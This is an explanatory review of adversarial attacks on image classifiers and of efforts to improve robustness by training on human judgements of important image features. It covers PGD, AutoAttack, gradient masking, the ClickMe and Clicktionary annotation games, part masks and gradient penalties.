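# Training image classifiers on human judgements of important features to resist adversarial attacks

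## Adversarial examples and the case for human feature annotations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, labels correctly. An attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then names a different object. Researchers have studied the effect since about 2013 and have proposed many defences, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be incorrect.

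One family of defences draws on human judgement, because people do not notice the image changes that fool classifiers. Researchers ask people which parts of an image matter for its label. People may draw a mask around the object, click on informative spots, or outline parts such as a wheel or a beak. Any such record is called a feature annotation. The researchers then train the classifier to rely on the marked features, hoping that a model that depends on the same features as people will be about as hard to fool.

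### How an attack works

A classifier computes a score for each class from an image's pixel values and picks the class with the highest score. Because this computation is arithmetic, one can calculate how fast a score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. These derivatives, taken for every pixel, form the input gradient. Attackers use it to work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel. Researchers who want to explain a model's decision use it as an importance map, which shows how much each pixel matters.

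The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Under the l-infinity norm, ε limits the change to any single pixel value. Under the l2 norm, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the step for an l-infinity budget as

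$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model with weights θ does worse on the correct label y. The attacker takes the sign of the loss gradient at each pixel, moves the pixel by α in that direction, then applies the projection Π, which pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed set S.

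Suppose a toy classifier labels pictures of three pixels, each between 0 and 1. Its score is s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.7, and it answers "cat" when s is positive and "dog" otherwise. The picture (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) shows a cat and scores 0.2, so the classifier is right. The input gradient of the score is the list of weights, (2, −1, 0.5). The loss on a cat rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second. With a maximum change of ε = 0.1 per pixel and a step size of α = 0.04, one PGD step gives (0.56, 0.54, 0.36), which scores 0.06 and is still labelled "cat". A second step lowers the score to −0.08, and the answer becomes "dog". A third step would move every pixel 0.12 from its starting value, which is more than ε allows, so the projection limits each change to 0.10 and the final score is −0.15.

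The step does not depend on the size of the weights, so the third pixel moves as far as the first. In a linear model the attacker can therefore lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. That sum can be large for a real image. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. If each had a weight of only 0.01, the usual budget of 8/255 would move the score by almost 1.

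(A linear model doesn't really need several steps, since one step of size ε reaches the same point. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, which is why PGD takes many small steps, usually from a random starting point.)

Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations. For n training images and an l-infinity budget, that comes to

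$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

For each image x, the inner maximization finds the allowed perturbation δ that makes the loss largest. The outer minimization then chooses the weights that make the average of those worst losses small. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images, keeps the correct labels, updates the weights on the attacked versions, and repeats. For the three-pixel model, the worst perturbation can be computed exactly, and it shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Every weight therefore increases the shift an attacker can cause, and for a pixel that separates cats from dogs only faintly, this harm outweighs the benefit of using the pixel. The training procedure accounts for this without anyone having to identify the pixel.

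Results are reported as clean accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly before any attack, and adversarial accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest PGD attack. Later variants have done considerably better, but the original figure has changed little under stronger attacks.

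### Why a defence can look better than it is

A weak attack makes any defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced some of the inflated robustness figures to PGD itself. PGD uses a fixed step size, which often suits the model badly. It also usually uses cross-entropy as its loss. When the model gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predictions.

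Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the answer. Square Attack uses random search guided by the model's scores instead of gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components and got a lower adversarial accuracy than the original papers in 48 cases, by more than 10 percentage points in 13. The largest gap between attacks was for a CIFAR-10 model that had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under the full set (its developers had reported 31.4%). The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained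 model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are uninformative, so gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. Some used operations with no usable derivative, so the researchers substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Others randomised the image before classifying it, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

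A particularly clear case is the k-winners-take-all network, in which each layer keeps its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which activations survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless to an attacker. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that the network's designers intended this. The designers reported 52.4% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, but in Croce and Hein's tests the best gradient-based attack reduced it to 32.34%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. An attack with less information should not do better, and Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of gradient masking. Their other signs include one-step attacks that beat many-step ones, and attacks that sometimes fail even with no limit on the perturbation.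 *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) uses a constructed counterexample to show that a defense can pass these checks and still mask its gradients.

This matters especially for feature annotations because several of the training methods act directly on the input gradient. Training that pulls a model's gradients towards a human importance map may change what the model depends on, or it may only give the attacker misleading gradients.

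An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence, is the safeguard against overestimating a defence's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their own developers had evaluated with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack is a minimum test, which is how Croce and Hein present it.

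A more recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere" by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, was supported by an argument from human vision. It feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers through a sorting rule. Changing a blank image without limit to make the model classify it as "cat" produces visibly cat-like features, which suggested that the model relied on features people recognise. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured 61.8% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and 54.0% with plain PGD at 500 steps. They then attacked a copy of the model that used a simple average in place of the sorting rule, and the resulting images reduced the original model's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the model's randomness lowered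 it to 27.5%, and more steps with a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. These figures come from 100 test images, so each is uncertain by a couple of points. An earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the allowed size, but the drop is still very large after the correction. Zhang and colleagues concluded that arguments from human vision or interpretability help intuition but are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

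### Features that predict the label and mean nothing to people

Why should a human say in the matter help at all? The usual answer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature very broadly, as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation:

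$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful but non-robust feature correlates with the label on clean images, but an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation within the budget. In the toy example, a pixel that is on average 0.05 brighter in cats than in dogs would be such a feature, because a budget of 0.1 easily reverses the difference. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint pattern that no person can see. On this account, the attack works by changing these faint patterns.

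To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets. For one of them, they started with an unrelated random image for each training image and adjusted it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained model responded to it as it did to the original. The new image should then contain the features this robust model uses and little else that predicts the label. They trained a new classifier on these images, with no attacks during training, and tested it on the normal CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary model instead of the robust one.

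| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Adversarial accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images carrying a robust model's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images carrying an ordinary model's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

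Changing which features are available therefore improves robustness, with no change to the training method. The gain is well under half of what adversarial training gives at the larger budget, and clean accuracy falls by ten points. An adversarially trained model selected the features, without human judgement at any point.

The other dataset consists of training images that were perturbed very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned them to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled with that class. For example, a picture of a dog that the classifier now identifies as a cat is labelled "cat". To a person, the images look mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained only on them got 63.3% of the original, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images right, where guessing would give about 10%. In a harsher version, each class was given its own fixed wrong label, so the features a person would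 use consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained features that also predict "cat" in unaltered photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues report two qualifications. Goh showed that a little human-visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled version, though the harsher version guards against this. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that carry no predictive non-robust features, so such features can't explain all adversarial examples.

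### The superposition account

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead attribute adversarial examples to how a network stores its features. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, where activating one feature slightly activates its neighbours. On normal images the interference is small and the network learns to suppress it, but an attacker can activate many features at once so that their interference adds up. If a target feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 40 others, raising all 40 by 0.5 raises the target by 1, though nothing in the image resembles it.

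Gorton and Lewis's cleanest evidence comes from toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. These networks represent more features when each one occurs less often, so Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of superposition by changing how often features occurred. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension, except for one dip where features settle into opposite pairs. Adversarial training also lowered the number of features per dimension, so the influence ran both ways.

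The evidence from a real network is weaker. Nobody can measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a common image classifier, so the study instead measured how well a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a few separate features, could reconstruct that layer. Reconstruction was better for adversarially trained versions, as expected if they had less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. The study could not change superposition in a real network to test whether robustness would change as a result, and it acknowledges that other causes may also contribute.

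They also offer an explanation for the mislabelled photographs. A perturbation towards "cat" would activate an interfering mixture of circuits that are useful for recognising cats, so a new model could learn from it. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the fact and did not test it. Both accounts could be partly right. The difference between them matters a great deal for anyone collecting feature annotations, because a network could use exactly the features people use and still store them along overlapping directions.

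### The proposal as an argument

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that robust and interpretable models "will require explicitly encoding human priors into the training process". Their analysis treats adversarial training as one such prior, since a person chose the perturbation budget and so decided which changes should not matter. Annotations are another way to encode human knowledge. *UnMask* (2020) draws on the account of non-robust features and argues that an attacker who can flip a label with subtle pixel changes will find it much harder to alter all the parts of an object at once. *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* is based on the belief that richer annotation guides networks towards more robust features. A workshop paper, *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, expresses a similar hope for models of human visual attention.

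Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Attacks work by altering features that people do not use.
2. People can say which features they do use.
3. Training can make a model depend on those features and drop the rest.
4. A model trained in this way will therefore be harder to attack.

The three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, which also requires the features people use to be robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, as the model computes them and within the attacker's budget. Suppose the third pixel of the toy classifier is background, a person marks it as irrelevant, and training sets its weight to zero while leaving the cat's score at 0.2. The most the attacker can lower the score falls from 0.35 to 0.30. That is still more than enough to overcome the score of 0.2, using only the two pixels the person marked as important. Marking a place in an image also doesn't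 show which feature there matters, since a faint pattern can lie on top of the cat.

The premise that people can say which features they use depends on how researchers collect these judgements and how well annotators agree. Three kinds of training test whether a model can learn to use the same features: penalising it for using what people marked irrelevant, matching its importance maps to human ones, and classifying images through labelled parts. Researchers can examine whether attacks work through features people do not use by confining attacks to the inside or outside of a marked region, or by asking people to judge attacked images. Whether training on human judgements makes a model more robust should be judged by its accuracy under adaptive attacks, compared with that of models trained without annotations.

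## How human judgements of important features are collected

Much of the work on feature annotations uses ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers collect the annotations in several ways, and the choice of task matters because people may look at one part of an image, click on another and need to see a third to recognise the object.

### Showing parts of an image to another player

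One way to find out which parts of an image people need in order to recognise it is to cut it down until they no longer can. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) noted in *Clicktionary* that an earlier study of this kind took about 14,000 participants to cover ten images, and they built an online game for pairs instead. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph, while the other, the student, sees a blank square and a text box. The teacher clicks on a spot that seems informative and then moves the mouse as if painting, which uncovers small patches of the photograph on the student's screen. The student types guesses until one is right ("dog" is enough for a border collie). The players swap roles after each round and get through 110 images in about 20 minutes. At roughly $8 an hour, one pair's record of one image costs about 5 cents.

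The rules are meant to stop teachers from giving hints by other means. After the teacher clicks, patches keep appearing at the cursor until the student answers, and each new patch must lie close to the last one. Otherwise a teacher could scatter patches over the whole object, and the student might guess it from their outline. The student starts from a blank square because a blurred picture would already give away the general scene, as the same group explained in a revised account of the game, *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* Other projects do start from a blurred picture. In VQA-HAT, for example, people sharpen as little of the picture as they can while answering a question about it. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports that this collection has nearly 60,000 question-image pairs and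 that people sometimes sharpen irrelevant regions, which adds noise.

Clicktionary produced maps for 200 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, but the difficulty of finding enough pairs of players kept it from growing much further. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaced the student with a neural network and named the new game ClickMe. The player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints over the parts most informative for recognising it. The network receives only the painted parts, slightly enlarged. A round ends when the right category is among the network's top five guesses, or after 7 seconds. Players earn more points when the network recognises the image faster, and high scorers won gift cards.

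Over eight months in 2017, ClickMe's 1,235 participants played an average of 380 images each and produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. Rounds lasted up to 7 seconds, so this took at most about 920 hours of play, or 17 seconds per image. Players favored the faces of animals, including snakes, and the fronts and distinctive parts of vehicles, such as wheels and cockpits. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses ClickMe as the benchmark for what people find important in an image.

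### From clicks to a map

A researcher has to combine the players' clicks into one importance map per image. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, describe the value at each pixel as the probability that a participant clicks on it. For n players, that is

$$M(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k(p)$$

where c is 1 if player k painted over pixel p and 0 otherwise. Suppose two players mark a picture of a cat. Both paint the eyes, one paints an ear and neither touches the carpet. The eyes get 1, the ear 0.5 and the carpet 0.

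ClickMe averages about 2.4 maps per image, so the "probability" for any single image is a very rough estimate. Linsley and colleagues also blurred the maps with a window 49 pixels wide before training on them, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the human data are not precise to the pixel. This imprecision is a limitation for a defence, because PGD can alter each pixel separately.

Some of the agreement or disagreement between annotators comes from the rule used to combine their clicks. In the first version of Clicktionary, a patch scored i/j, where i is its place in the sequence and j is the total number of patches in the round. The first of ten patches got 0.1 and the last got 1, on the assumption that the last patch is what enables the student to recognise the image. The revised version counted how often teachers uncovered each pixel. Agreement between people rose from 0.79 to 0.88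 in one experiment and from 0.60 to 0.79 in another, although both versions describe the same numbers of participants and the same image categories.

### How well people agree

These agreement figures are rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels in two maps when each is sorted from most to least important. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For ClickMe, Fel and colleagues randomly split the participants into two halves and correlated the halves' average maps. They repeated this 1,000 times and got a mean of 0.66. Linsley and colleagues compared individual players and got 0.58 for two people marking the same image and 0.18 for two people marking different images.

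*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, a 2025 article by ClickMe's developers, describes the maps as highly consistent across individuals. That seems a little generous, because two players agree far more than by chance, but a correlation of 0.58 still allows considerable disagreement about particular regions. Researchers usually divide a model's correlation with the human maps by the correlation between people's maps. If the human correlation is 0.66, a model that correlates at 0.33 is "50% aligned", and a 100% aligned model matches people only as well as they match one another.

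Clicktionary's split-half correlations of 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85 are much higher than ClickMe's, but they don't show that a human partner makes players more consistent. Each half of a Clicktionary experiment averages the maps of several pairs, whereas half of the ClickMe players for an image may be one person. Averaging removes individual quirks and so raises the correlation. Skill seems to matter, since pairs that needed fewer patches produced more concentrated maps and agreed with each other more closely.

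Maps of unrelated photographs correlate with each other, probably because they tend to be brightest near the middle. Fel and colleagues found this centre bias when they averaged all the ClickMe maps into one. They then used the average map as a guess for every image, and it matched the human maps better than the importance maps from half of the 84 networks they tested. They attribute the bias mostly to where objects sit in ImageNet photographs, rather than to a habit of clicking in the middle. A model can get a moderate score for agreeing with people just by favouring the centre of the image, so the average map's score is a better baseline than zero.

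### Whether the marked regions help people

People might agree on where to click even if those regions aren't the ones they need to see to recognise an image, so Linsley and colleagues ran a timed experiment on 80 photographs. Participants had 550 milliseconds to see an image and press a key for "animal" or "not an animal". Scrambled noise hid most of the image, and the visible part grew outwards from its most important pixel. For 60 participants, importance was based on ClickMe maps. For another 60, it was based on maps from Salicon, a dataset that uses mouse movements during free viewing as a substitute for eye tracking. Linsley and colleagues equalised the number of important pixels in the two kinds of map and moved the visible region to the centre of the screen, so neither its size nor its position should explain a difference between the groups.

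The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy when 40% of the marked features were visible, or 6% of the image. The Salicon group reached its best accuracy only when it saw the whole image. This is good evidence that ClickMe regions contain enough information for quick recognition, and that they are more useful for it than regions that merely attract attention.

Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with 199 participants on the 200 Clicktionary images, in greyscale. They wanted to compare how human and network accuracy grows as more of the important region appears, so they didn't include a second group with a different kind of map. Their test therefore can't show whether Clicktionary regions are better than other regions of the same size.

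Both experiments tested a very easy distinction. A face is enough to tell an elephant from a couch, but may not be enough to choose among 1,000 categories, many of which look alike. The photographs also had no adversarial perturbations, so the results are evidence that people can point to features they use, but not that those features are robust.

### Human needs or network needs

ClickMe players earned points when a network recognised the image, so they had a reason to learn which clicks helped it. The maps might then show the features that help that network, VGG16, recognise images instead of the features that help humans. Linsley and colleagues argue that players had little chance to learn this. The average player saw 380 images drawn from 1,000 categories, and the game did not tell players how their clicks appeared to the network. The 200 most frequent players also showed no sign of learning.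 The network answered correctly in 53.64% of rounds in the first half of their games and 53.61% in the second half.

ClickMe maps correlated at 0.59 with maps from Clicktionary, the two-human game, on ten images that appeared in both. Maps from two separate Clicktionary experiments had correlated at 0.55 on a set of ten images, so replacing the human partner made no obvious difference. Ten images is a small sample, though, and the figures for frequent players are more convincing.

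The network does influence the maps in another way, because a round ends when it recognises the object. If it recognises a school bus after one second, the player has painted only one spot, and the map doesn't show which part is the second most useful. In about half of the rounds, the network never recognised the object and the player painted for the full 7 seconds. Linsley and colleagues kept the maps from both kinds of round. Most plausibly, the player determined where the clicks went, and the network partly determined how much of the object they covered.

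In both games, the map also depends on which parts of the image the player believes are informative. Clicktionary tests this belief during play, because another person must recognise the object from the uncovered patches. There is no such test during play in ClickMe, and the timed experiment covers only 80 images.

### Boxes and eye movements

A bounding box is a rectangle drawn around an object. It is simple to draw and store, but it includes any background in its corners and treats every pixel inside it as equally important. Linsley and colleagues tested how much this loss of detail matters by drawing a box around each ClickMe map and training a classifier on the boxes instead of the maps. On the ClickMe images, the classifier's error rate was 49.29% with the maps, 58.14% with the boxes and 53.90% with no annotations. When they trained on all of ImageNet, where only about one image in six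 had a map, the maps lowered the error from 27.28% to 26.17% and the boxes made almost no difference (27.24%). These results show that the detail carries information about the category, but they don't measure robustness to adversarial attacks because the test images were clean.

Eye tracking uses a camera to record where people's gaze rests, so they don't have to decide what is important. Researchers turn these points, called fixations, into a map. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used two open collections that cover the same photographs. In COCO-Search18, people looked for a named object such as a clock. In COCO-FreeView, ten other people looked at each photograph for 5 seconds to prepare for a memory test. For 4,887 images, COCO-Search18 supplied 166,868 fixations and COCO-FreeView supplied 612,346. The study counted the fixations at each location,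 smoothed the counts and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. It gave every fixation the same weight, regardless of how long it lasted.

How gaze should be interpreted depends heavily on the viewer's task. People viewing a picture freely look at whatever attracts their attention, which need not help them name the object. Clicktionary maps correlated at only 0.14 with Salicon's free-viewing maps for the same photographs. Some newer collections are designed to record gaze that is closer to what people use for recognition. In *Gaze-Guided Learning* (2025), participants first looked freely at two images from different categories, then saw one of them again for a more focused look.

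Freely available gaze datasets are also still scarce because eye-tracking equipment and software are expensive, according to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026). The gaze collection just described covers about one-fortieth as many images as ClickMe.

### Clicks left over from ordinary labelling

The workers who labelled ImageNet looked at pages of candidate photographs and clicked on those that showed a named category. The dataset kept their choices but not the positions of the clicks. Han, Choe and colleagues (2023), in *Neglected Free Lunch*, repeated the procedure with online workers and recorded every click and mouse movement, which they called annotation byproducts. This cost $24,000 with one worker per image, or about 2 cents per image. Using ten workers per image, as the original project did, would have cost $240,000. The byproducts are free only if they are recorded during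 labelling that someone is already paying for.

About 42% of ImageNet's training images have bounding boxes. For images with both a box and a click, the click fell inside the box 82.9% of the time. The researchers did the same for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each. Workers dragged an icon for each category onto the object, and 92.3% of the icons landed on the right object. The COCO work cost $10,000 for 82,783 images, or about 12 cents each.

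Workers click on a photograph of a bulldog to select it, not to point out what makes it a bulldog, so the click gives at best a rough location for the object. Han and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the click position as a side task, and compared this with predicting a random point. For one small vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, clean accuracy was 74.1% without the side task, 74.8% with random points and 75.3% with real clicks. More than half of the gain therefore came from having a side task at all. Real clicks helped more on tests that changed the background or moved the object, which fits the idea that they discourage shortcuts.

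### Outlining parts

Part masks are the most detailed annotations in common use, and the slowest to make. For *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 100 training photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The resulting 100,000 images have 406,364 masks. The team reused masks from an earlier dataset, PartImageNet, for 90 categories and annotated the other 910 themselves.

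The researchers first had to decide what the parts of each object are. They took lists of parts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, where a hammer consists of a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. If Wikidata didn't clearly list an object's parts, they asked volunteers which parts seemed important for recognising it. For most four-legged animals, the volunteers chose the head, body, foot and tail, and they added horns for a ram. A flatworm has no useful parts, so the whole animal counts as one part.

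The annotators then outlined every part so that the masks together covered the object. One person handled all 100 images of a category to keep the boundaries consistent, so each category's masks reflect one person's sense of where a head ends and a body begins. Inspectors checked ten random images per category, and if two failed, the annotators had to redo the whole category. Li and colleagues don't report a figure for agreement between annotators comparable to ClickMe's 0.66.

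Part masks also differ from click maps in that they don't show which part of an object people rely on. The volunteers helped choose the list of parts, but nobody ranked the parts in a given photograph. A dog's body and face both get a mask, although ClickMe players would mostly paint the face. Since the masks must cover the whole object, together they separate it from the background.

Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the work. That is 5.3 minutes per image for the 91,000 newly annotated images, or 4.8 minutes if all 100,000 are counted. At these rates, annotating all 1,281,167 training images would take between 102,000 and 113,000 hours, not counting inspection. The same fifty people, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need slightly more than a year. That is too much work for most university laboratories, but possible for a large company.

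| Annotation | Images annotated | Effort per image | Same effort for all ImageNet training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClickMe maps | 196,499 | At most 17 seconds of play | At most 6,000 hours |
| Clicks recorded during labelling | About 1.27 million | About 2 cents | $24,000 |
| Part masks | 100,000 | About 5 minutes | 102,000 to 113,000 hours |

Some other collections are larger in some respects. PACO, an older dataset, has about 641,000 part masks but covers only 75 kinds of object. *PARTONOMY* (2025) combines PACO and two other existing datasets, one of them PartImageNet, with newly drawn masks. *PartNeXt* (2025) has 350,187 labelled parts, but they belong to 23,519 three-dimensional computer models rather than to photographs. Annotators took 5 to 6 minutes per model, about as long as for a photograph in PartImageNet++. Neither PARTONOMY nor PartNeXt provides masks for the ImageNet photographs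 that still lack them. Li and colleagues generated those masks with a network trained on the 100,000 annotated images, so people had outlined the parts in fewer than one in twelve of the images used to train their part-supervised classifier.

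## Penalising a model for using features people marked irrelevant

A mask can specify which pixels a classifier should ignore. People's masks are often slightly wrong, and if the marked pixels were deleted from the training images, the model could learn nothing from any that mattered. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) therefore keeps every pixel and penalises the model for depending on the marked ones.

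### The gradient penalty

They measured dependence by the input gradient. For images n, pixels d and classes k, their loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the classification error. Here ŷ is the probability the model gives a class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the term grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. In the middle term, A is 1 where a person marked a pixel irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so only the squared gradients at the marked pixels are added up. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the model's weights θ small and so makes its output change more smoothly.

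Suppose an image has four pixels, two on a cat and two on the carpet, and a person marks the carpet as irrelevant, so A = (0, 0, 1, 1). The model's cat score has weights (2, −1, 0.5, 1.5), and the model gives "cat" a probability p of 0.9. The sum of the two classes' log-probabilities changes by 1 − 2p, or −0.8, for each unit of score. Its gradient is −0.8 times the weights, or (−1.6, 0.8, −0.4, −1.2). The mask removes the first two entries, leaving a penalty of 0.4² + 1.2² = 1.6. If λ₁ is 0.1, this adds 0.16 to a classification error of about 0.105. Halving both carpet weights while keeping p at 0.9 would cut the penalty from 1.6 to 0.4. The weight of 2 on the first cat pixel adds nothing to this penalty and only a little to the weight decay term.

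(The factor 1 − 2p has an odd consequence. When p is 0.5 the penalty is zero, however much the model uses the carpet.)

Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the relevant pixels, because even relevant pixels should have small gradients when an image is far from the boundary between classes, and it is hard to know in advance how large the gradients should be. Choosing the penalty's weight, λ₁, is also hard, because the usual method is to pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out images, and these may contain the same misleading feature as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the classification error, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

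### Experiments with planted shortcuts

The main image test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network scored 96% on the ordinary MNIST test images but only 55% on the Decoy MNIST ones, despite 99.6% accuracy in training. Penalising the gradient on the squares restored test accuracy to the ordinary level.

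Another dataset combined measurements of tumours with measurements of iris flowers, so that both predicted the label. The model's accuracy averaged 92%, but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they penalised the model for using those measurements, removing them made almost no difference.

Experiments on a toy dataset of 5 × 5 colour images show how many masks the method needs. Two rules classified the images perfectly: whether the four corners matched, and whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising its use of the corners made it switch to the top-row rule, but this required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. When every training batch included some masked images, 50 masks were enough. Penalising the use of everything except the corners also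 reduced the number of training images needed for 95% accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100.

Ross and colleagues also tried a version that needs no annotation. They train a network normally, mark the pixels where its gradient is at least about two-thirds of its largest value, and train a new network with a penalty on those pixels. Repeating this produces several networks that use different features. An expert can then compare these few networks and pick the one with the best reasons, instead of marking thousands of images. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored ordinary accuracy, but by the last repetition the network was using the grey squares again in some cases. On the toy images, the third network did no better than guessing, because the penalties had excluded both rules.

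### Resisting shortcuts and resisting attackers

These experiments all measure resistance to shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. Ross and colleagues changed the squares at random and left the digit alone, whereas an adversarial attacker examines the model first and may change any pixel. They ran no such attack and mention adversarial examples only as a possible future use.

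A model therefore succeeds on Decoy MNIST if it does as well as an ordinary network does on ordinary digits. This doesn't show that the model resists attacks, because ordinary networks are easy to attack, as Ilyas and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 showed.

A small attack couldn't easily exploit the grey squares. Shades for neighbouring digits are 25 grey levels apart, so an attacker must change a square by more than 12 levels before its shade is closer to that of another digit. The usual CIFAR-10 budget allows only 8. At that budget the shade is a robust feature, and adversarial training wouldn't teach a model to stop using it. (Attacks on MNIST often allow much larger changes, which would erase the difference between shades.) Hospital tags on X-rays, a well-known shortcut in medical imaging, are probably similar, in that they mislead a classifier in a new hospital but are too visible for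 an attacker to add or remove with tiny changes.

### Flat at the training images, steep elsewhere

The penalty can fail even as a defence against shortcuts, because a gradient only describes how the model responds to very small changes to an image. Suppose a carpet pixel with value z adds 20(z − 0.5)² to the cat score, and z = 0.5 in a training image. The gradient with respect to z is 40(z − 0.5), which is zero at that image, so the penalty for that pixel is zero too. But brightening the pixel to 0.8 raises the score by 1.8.

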